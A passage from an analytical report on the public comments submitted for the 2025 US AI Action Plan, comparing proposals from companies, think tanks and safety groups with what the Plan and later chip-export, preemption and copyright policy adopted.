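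The Institute for Progress argued that companies needed encouragement to protect their most valuable property because of a market failure. Developers were racing one another, so any company that spent enough on security to keep out China's best hackers risked falling behind competitors that didn't. The institute added that no AI training data centre yet met the standard that the research organisation RAND considered necessary against routine attacks by the most capable states.

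The think tank's main proposal, which covered both security and energy, was for the government to create "Special Compute Zones" where developers could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts on federal land, at retired coal plants or near nuclear stations. Officials would speed up environmental reviews and use the Defense Production Act to get scarce turbines and transformers to the sites. In return, companies would have to meet strict security requirements. This would give careful companies an advantage over their rivals, but it would also weaken environmental scrutiny.

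Anthropic also asked for a large amount of electricity, but did not make security a condition of it. It projected that training a single frontier model would take about 5 gigawatts by 2027, and proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by the same year. That would be enough to train ten such models at once, although some of the power would go to running models for customers. The target also exceeded the worldwide growth in AI power demand that Google had cited for 2024 to 2026. To reach it, Anthropic proposed faster permits, quicker approval of transmission lines, and putting power plants and data centres on federal property. The date was very ambitious, since a new transmission line can take a decade.

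Anthropic also treated energy as a security issue. It warned that American developers who could not find power at home might move their data centres to authoritarian countries that offered it cheaply, where the host government could steal model weights or threaten to cut off operations. The risk is real, but Anthropic wants cheaper electricity and so has an obvious interest in stressing it.

The same interest is visible in Anthropic's request that the government identify every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to it. To get better evidence of AI's economic effects, Anthropic also proposed that the Census Bureau ask people and businesses how they use AI, and that the White House work with Congress to study how AI might change the tax base.

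### Contracts and voluntary standards

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, proposed safeguards that the administration could impose quickly, mainly through federal contracts. Any laboratory that built state-of-the-art models and sold to the government would have to demonstrate robust protections against helping users make biological weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. Intelligence agencies would offer to test laboratories' defences by attacking them, and a company that refused could not receive sensitive contracts. This approach avoids a long fight in Congress but does not bind developers that don't want government business.

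Americans for Responsible Innovation also wanted cloud companies to check who their customers were, because a foreign group that could not buy chips could still rent them through an American intermediary. The organisation said that hacking, scams and radicalisation, unlike designing a virus, depend on running thousands of copies of a model at once, so the rental of computing power is a good place to intervene against them. To spread the checks abroad, it proposed keeping the Diffusion Rule and giving better chip access to countries that enforced them. It also asked the government to protect employees who report dangerous activity, even if the activity is not clearly illegal.

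CDT was more concerned with harms that AI was already causing. It wanted NIST to keep developing voluntary standards and to cover discrimination, privacy and systems that do not work, in addition to weapons risks. Federal agencies had reported 2,133 uses of AI in 2024, three times as many as a year earlier. CDT asked that people receive notice and a chance to appeal when AI affects them in high-risk settings, and that prosecutors tell defendants when AI produced evidence or leads against them. It expressed "deep alarm" at reports that DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, was using AI to help decide on layoffs without explaining how.

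CDT based its argument on two executive orders from Trump's first term, which had told agencies to protect civil liberties and be open about their use of AI. It chose these orders to suit its audience, since the administration could not dismiss CDT's requests outright without rejecting its own earlier policy.

CDT sided with Meta on open models. Nobody can publish model weights online for Americans alone, so an export ban would in effect ban open release. CDT thought the evidence did not justify this "at this time", and that under a ban foreign developers would turn to Chinese models. But it wanted the government to monitor what open models could do, in case restrictions became necessary.

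### Moratoriums, licences and off-switches

The Future of Life Institute took the opposite view of open weights. *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) proposed export controls on the most dangerous models, with no exception for open release. NIST would decide which models to cover after considering whether they could enable catastrophic cyberattacks or help terrorists make biological weapons. Van Beek observed that terms of service are unlikely to stop a foreign agent who already has the weights.

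Van Beek, who had advised Senator John Thune for 20 years, was writing to a Republican White House. His first section proposed ways to "protect the presidency" from losing power to an out-of-control AI. He called for a moratorium on future systems that could escape human control, including those that could improve or copy themselves. He also proposed requiring developers to install an off-switch in every advanced system, which would halt it automatically if it behaved dangerously and keep it off until a person restarted it.

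The institute wanted a similar mechanism in hardware. Chips in large clusters would stop working if they left an approved area or did not receive regular authorisation from approved servers. The Institute for Progress liked geolocation but warned against insecure "kill switches", which could erode foreign trust in American chips. The disagreement is partly about purpose, since knowing where a chip is may be enough to stop smuggling, but stopping a dangerous system requires being able to turn it off.

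Van Beek did not say how officials would recognise a system that might escape control. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, gave numerical thresholds for regulation in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), which proposed turning the AI Safety Institute into an independent regulator with bipartisan commissioners. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and a further licence for each application. Data centres would need a licence if they could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that speed, a data centre running continuously would take over three years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the rule would also cover data centres far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

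ControlAI proposed banning AI that surpasses humans in general tasks and AI that improves other AI, and letting a safety board order dangerous models shut down. It reasoned that nobody knows how to control such systems, so superintelligence would threaten the United States "no matter who creates it". If that is right, most of the other filings rest on a mistake, because the country that wins the race would lose control along with everyone else. But the United States would give up its lead for nothing if ControlAI is wrong or if China keeps developing such systems anyway. ControlAI therefore urged Trump to negotiate a deal under which other countries, including China, would adopt equivalent rules, though it did not explain how anyone would verify compliance.

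The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to threaten human extinction, submitted a more cautious proposal. According to MIRI's summary, its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action* called for more government expertise, continued American leadership, coordination with China and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. MIRI argued that these steps made sense whatever officials believed about the risk of extinction.

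MIRI's other work that spring was blunter. Its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from May, connected chip controls to a coordinated pause in dangerous development. The same month, MIRI researchers compared several possible futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), including today's light regulation, an attempt by one country to control AI worldwide, and a standoff in which states sabotage one another's projects. They found the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in all but one, where governments build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere (an "Off Switch") and then agree to use it.

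## What the comments contained as a whole and how far policy followed them

Individuals sent 9,313 of the 10,068 filings, or about 93%, while companies, think tanks and safety groups wrote only a small share. About 95% of the individuals' filings concerned AI and copyright, and many of these commenters worried about artists. Protection for creative work was by far the most common concern among the people who wrote in, but the Plan does not mention copyright.

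### Counting the filings

The Institute for Progress (IFP) used AI to sort the comments and published its counts in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), five days after OSTP released the filings. It judged over 90% of the individuals' filings to be extremely short, negative and without substance. About 40% were anonymous or carried an obvious pseudonym, although the notice had told respondents to give a name.

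Some of the letters came from organised campaigns. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) includes two that are nearly identical, except that one writer is an artist in the animation industry and the other owns a small animation business. Both complain about a "recent demand" by OpenAI and Google for "special carve outs in copyright law", which strongly suggests that they were answering this request. People who adapt a template may still agree with all of it, but the number of such letters partly reflects how well someone organised the campaign. NITRD's removal of duplicates distorts the count in the other direction, because it may have excluded people who sent exact copies while keeping those who changed a few words.

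IFP extracted 4,784 policy recommendations from 721 filings by organisations, about 6.6 per filing. Infrastructure was among the most common topics, with 1,129 recommendations. Another 721 concerned security, 662 talent and education, 605 evidence of AI's risks, 476 government procurement and 462 basic science. Only 194 concerned export controls and 156 open-source AI, the topics over which the companies disagreed most. Most of the recommendations on export controls asked the government to strengthen or improve them. Frontier developers tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks, and concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and engagement abroad.

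These numbers are useful for comparing topics but are a poor measure of how much anyone cared. A recommendation could fall under several topics, and an organisation that made 20 brief suggestions counted for more than one that argued at length for a single measure. IFP also had an interest in the result. It had filed its own proposals on chips, security and energy, which it did not mention when it published the counts, and it described in detail only topics that overlapped with its own work. It gave no error rate for how it sorted the recommendations.

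Three Harvard researchers, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), published more about their method in *The People Have Spoken*. They read 45 filings closely and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash classify all 10,068 by type of sender and by outlook, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on the type of institution about 99% of the time and on outlook about 85% of the time. These figures measure consistency more than accuracy, since both models can make the same mistake. The researchers also instructed Gemini to label a comment "National Security Hawk" if it stressed American leadership in international competition. OSTP had asked for ways to secure American dominance, so a respondent could get that label just by repeating the notice's language.

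Carvão and colleagues discarded 485 filings as unserious, off-topic or too vague, and sorted the rest into "Big Tech" (16), "Small Tech" (249) and "Civil Society" (9,318). The last category includes private individuals, trade associations and companies such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo, so it is too broad to support conclusions about civil society in the usual sense.

The number of filings discarded depends on what a researcher counts as substantive. IFP considered more than 8,000 individual filings non-substantive, while the Harvard team discarded fewer than 500 filings in total. A two-line demand that AI companies pay artists contains no detailed policy, but it expresses an opinion about policy. However, Carvão and colleagues claim too much when they call the filings a "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI", because the respondents chose themselves and a pollster could not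 correct for that without knowing who they were.

The close reading is more informative, mainly about divisions within industry. IBM, Microsoft and Intel argued that customers would not adopt AI they did not trust, and supported voluntary standards and documentation. Venture capital firms were more hostile to regulation than most large technology companies. One, True Ventures, called mandatory assessments of algorithms a "gut punch to startups". Both groups wanted federal preemption of state laws, large companies so that they could operate nationally under one set of rules, and investors because startups cannot afford lawyers for 50 states. Civil society groups were more inclined to let states experiment.

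Tran and colleagues instead studied how much evidence commenters give to officials. They pooled 40 federal requests and proposed rules on AI, so their results are not specific to the Action Plan request. They removed near-copies and anything under two pages, which left 2,664 comments. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. This is some evidence against the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material in public comments. It doesn't show that officials gave the better-documented comments more weight, and companies can also make their case through lobbying and testimony to Congress.

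### What the Plan adopted

The White House then published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It contains more than 90 recommendations for federal agencies, nearly all of which the agencies could carry out under existing law. Requests that needed an act of Congress therefore had little chance of being included.

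| Issue | Main requests | The Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and permitting | Faster permits, more power lines, federal land; 50 more gigawatts by 2027 (Anthropic) | Faster environmental review, federal land and grid upgrades, but no target for new power |
| Testing | Keep the AI Safety Institute (Anthropic); license developers (ControlAI) | The renamed institute to test models in partnership with developers; no licences |
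| Export controls | Restrict the H20, track chips, stop smuggling | Stronger enforcement, possible location checks and new controls on chipmaking parts; nothing on the H20 |
| Open models | No export controls (Meta, CDT); controls on the most dangerous models (Future of Life Institute) | Encourage open models and leave release to developers |
| State laws | Federal preemption (OpenAI, Google) | Limit some AI funding for states with burdensome rules |
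| Copyright | Defend fair use (AI companies); require licences (publishers and artists) | Nothing |
| Privacy | A national privacy law (Google and others) | No new law or protections |
| High-risk uses | Notice and appeal for people affected (CDT); risk-based rules | No new rules; guidelines for agencies testing their own systems |

Respondents got most of what they wanted on energy. The White House proposed exempting more data-centre work from full environmental review, extending a fast-track permitting process and keeping existing power plants open. IAPP, which compared the Plan with 755 organisational filings, concluded that the administration went further on permitting than the commenters had. It also counted AI education and cooperation between government and industry among the requests granted. The comparison is a reasonable guide to broad themes, but it relies on what IAPP's analysts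 considered "significant trends" and gives no count for any of them.

On testing, the administration gave Anthropic and OpenAI much of what they asked for. It made CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, responsible for evaluating frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for checking foreign models for back doors. But the White House did not adopt Anthropic's proposal to make tests compulsory if evidence of critical risks emerged. It also asked CAISI to examine whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, which had little to do with safety.

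Several narrower proposals also have counterparts in the Plan. Omaar wanted controls on the parts that Chinese chipmakers bought abroad, and the White House called for new controls on the "sub-systems" of chipmaking machines. IFP promoted chips that reveal their location, and the White House told officials to "explore" using that feature. Anthropic wanted AI in every federal task that involved processing text or images, and the White House proposed that all federal employees whose work could benefit have access to frontier language models.

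CDT did worst among the groups whose filings dealt mainly with present harms. It had asked NIST to cover discrimination in its standards. The White House instead told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation, and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. According to IAPP, many other organisations had praised that framework as it stood.

On the day the administration released the Plan, Trump signed three executive orders, which, unlike the Plan, bind federal agencies. Two dealt with data-centre permits and AI exports, both common subjects in the filings. The third, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, addressed an issue that IAPP found only a few organisations had made a priority.

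*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the letters to OSTP with the Plan using topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's effect on life, while other groups wrote more about its development. The Plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and reflected individuals' concerns less. That is consistent with the Plan's silence on copyright, but texts that share a topic can take different positions on it. Anthropic and Omaar, for example, both wrote about chip controls but disagreed about how much to rely on them.

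### Did the filings change anything?

Even a close match between a comment and a White House proposal may not mean that one was copied from the other. True Ventures proposed an "AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center" through which companies would warn one another about cyberattacks, and the White House proposed a centre with the same name. Banks, hospitals and power companies already have centres called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, so anyone who wanted one for AI would probably have chosen that name.

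Tran and colleagues review computational studies of large sets of comments in ordinary rulemaking. These studies find at best weak links between what commenters request and what the final rules contain. Other work in the review finds that businesses have disproportionate influence, so the research doesn't show that comments have no effect.

Better evidence comes from Dean Ball, the OSTP adviser who drafted most of the Plan. On the day of its release, he thanked the thousands of commenters in Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan* and called their input "essential". He gave no example, and officials generally thank people who take part in consultations. After leaving government, he was more specific in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. He said many comments were very helpful and a few were "extremely useful", including detailed proposals on power for data centres that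 helped him learn the subject.

This is the clearest direct evidence that the filings mattered, and it concerns the subject on which respondents and the Plan agreed most. Ball did not name any recommendation that was in the Plan only because a respondent had proposed it. He said he had done most of his research for the Plan before joining the White House. By late April the draft was about 75% similar to the published version, and he spent most of the remaining time negotiating with agencies. The filings could have shaped that draft, since the comment deadline had passed six weeks earlier. But the public first saw them on 24 April, so outside analyses of them came too late to affect most of the draft.

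Ball also described ideas he considered but left out. He wanted a section on agriculture, and dairy farmers' groups had offered views on AI that he would never have thought of, but he did not find enough proposals he was confident in. He knew of IFP's plan to offer federal land to data-centre developers in return for better security, but doubted the arrangement would last because a future administration could rewrite the lease to demand whatever it liked. The Plan offers federal land without asking for better security in return. In September 2025 the Energy Department nevertheless asked companies that wanted to build AI data centres at Idaho National Laboratory to submit a security plan, as the interviewer, who works at IFP, noted in the published transcript.

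The AI Now Institute's *White House Unveils Sweeping Plan to Win Global AI Race Through Deregulation* quotes the institute's directors as saying that "Big Tech interests" wrote the Plan. More than 90 organisations, including labour unions and consumer groups, published a rival "People's AI Action Plan" the day before the Plan's release and called the administration's approach "a massive handout to the tech industry". Taken literally, the claim that Big Tech interests wrote the Plan contradicts Ball's account. Karakanta and colleagues support the milder claim that the Plan served industry's priorities better than the public's.

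Businesses were pleased with the Plan. In reactions collected by the American Presidency Project, the chip designer Arm expected data centres to be built faster, Business Roundtable supported the measures on infrastructure and permits, and Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, called the Plan "quite strong". Some safety researchers also liked parts of it. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, welcomed the Plan's support for evaluation and for research into how models work. Joe O'Brien of IAPS, which studies AI policy and security, called that research programme "great to see" but wanted it to include problems that industry neglects, such as how AI systems behave when they interact.

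### Chip sales after the filings

Export policy changed several times after March 2025, largely independently of the Plan. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The decision made moot OpenAI's proposal to admit more countries to the top tier and Anthropic's proposal to lower the allowance for unlicensed orders. Google, which had complained about the burden on American cloud companies, got more than it had asked for. Ball later said that the rule had offended countries with its "strange classifications", though he saw merit in a simpler worldwide licensing system that favoured American companies.

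In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which was close to what Anthropic and IFP had requested a month earlier. In July, shortly before the Plan came out, the administration agreed to allow the sales. A month later Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from them.

The Plan could call for strict enforcement during this reversal because it did not say which chips the controls should cover. Ball told Statecraft that the Plan only asked officials to enforce whatever rules existed. That is a serious limitation for anyone who wanted to keep computing power from China, because better tracking would catch smuggled chips but would not stop sales the government had approved.

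In December 2025 Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that it would review applications case by case. The H200 has a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second, more than twice the limit IFP had proposed for unlicensed sales. Ball thought it reasonable to argue that selling China more chips would keep it dependent on American suppliers. But he thought such a policy needed published limits on how far the chips could exceed China's best and on how many companies could sell, so that everyone knew what to expect.

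### State laws and the 2026 framework

Companies that wanted preemption had to wait for Congress, which was reluctant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Three weeks later the White House put a weaker version into the Plan. The Plan directed agencies that distribute AI funding to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate", and the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state laws interfered with its work. It also said that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, without defining the term. IAPP judged that the administration had gone about as far toward a moratorium as it could without legislation.

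In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order on a national policy framework for AI that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and make states that had them ineligible for some federal broadband money. These measures could discourage states from legislating, but preempting state laws still required Congress to act, so Trump also told his advisers to draft legislation.

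The White House published the resulting recommendations to Congress on 20 March 2026. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that imposed undue burdens, while leaving states free to enforce general laws, such as those on fraud and child protection. It opposed creating a new federal AI regulator. It also proposed barring states from penalising developers when others used their models to break the law, which is close to what Google had sought in 2025. The recommendations went further than OpenAI's original proposal because they did not require companies to agree to federal testing in exchange for relief from state laws.

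On copyright, the administration later put in writing the view that Trump had expressed when he launched the Plan. It considered training on copyrighted material lawful but wanted the courts to settle the question. AI companies got political support, but not the statute that the Foundation for American Innovation had wanted or the executive order that Meta had wanted. The administration made a smaller concession to the thousands of individuals who had written about artists' work, suggesting that Congress consider letting rights holders negotiate payment collectively with AI companies.
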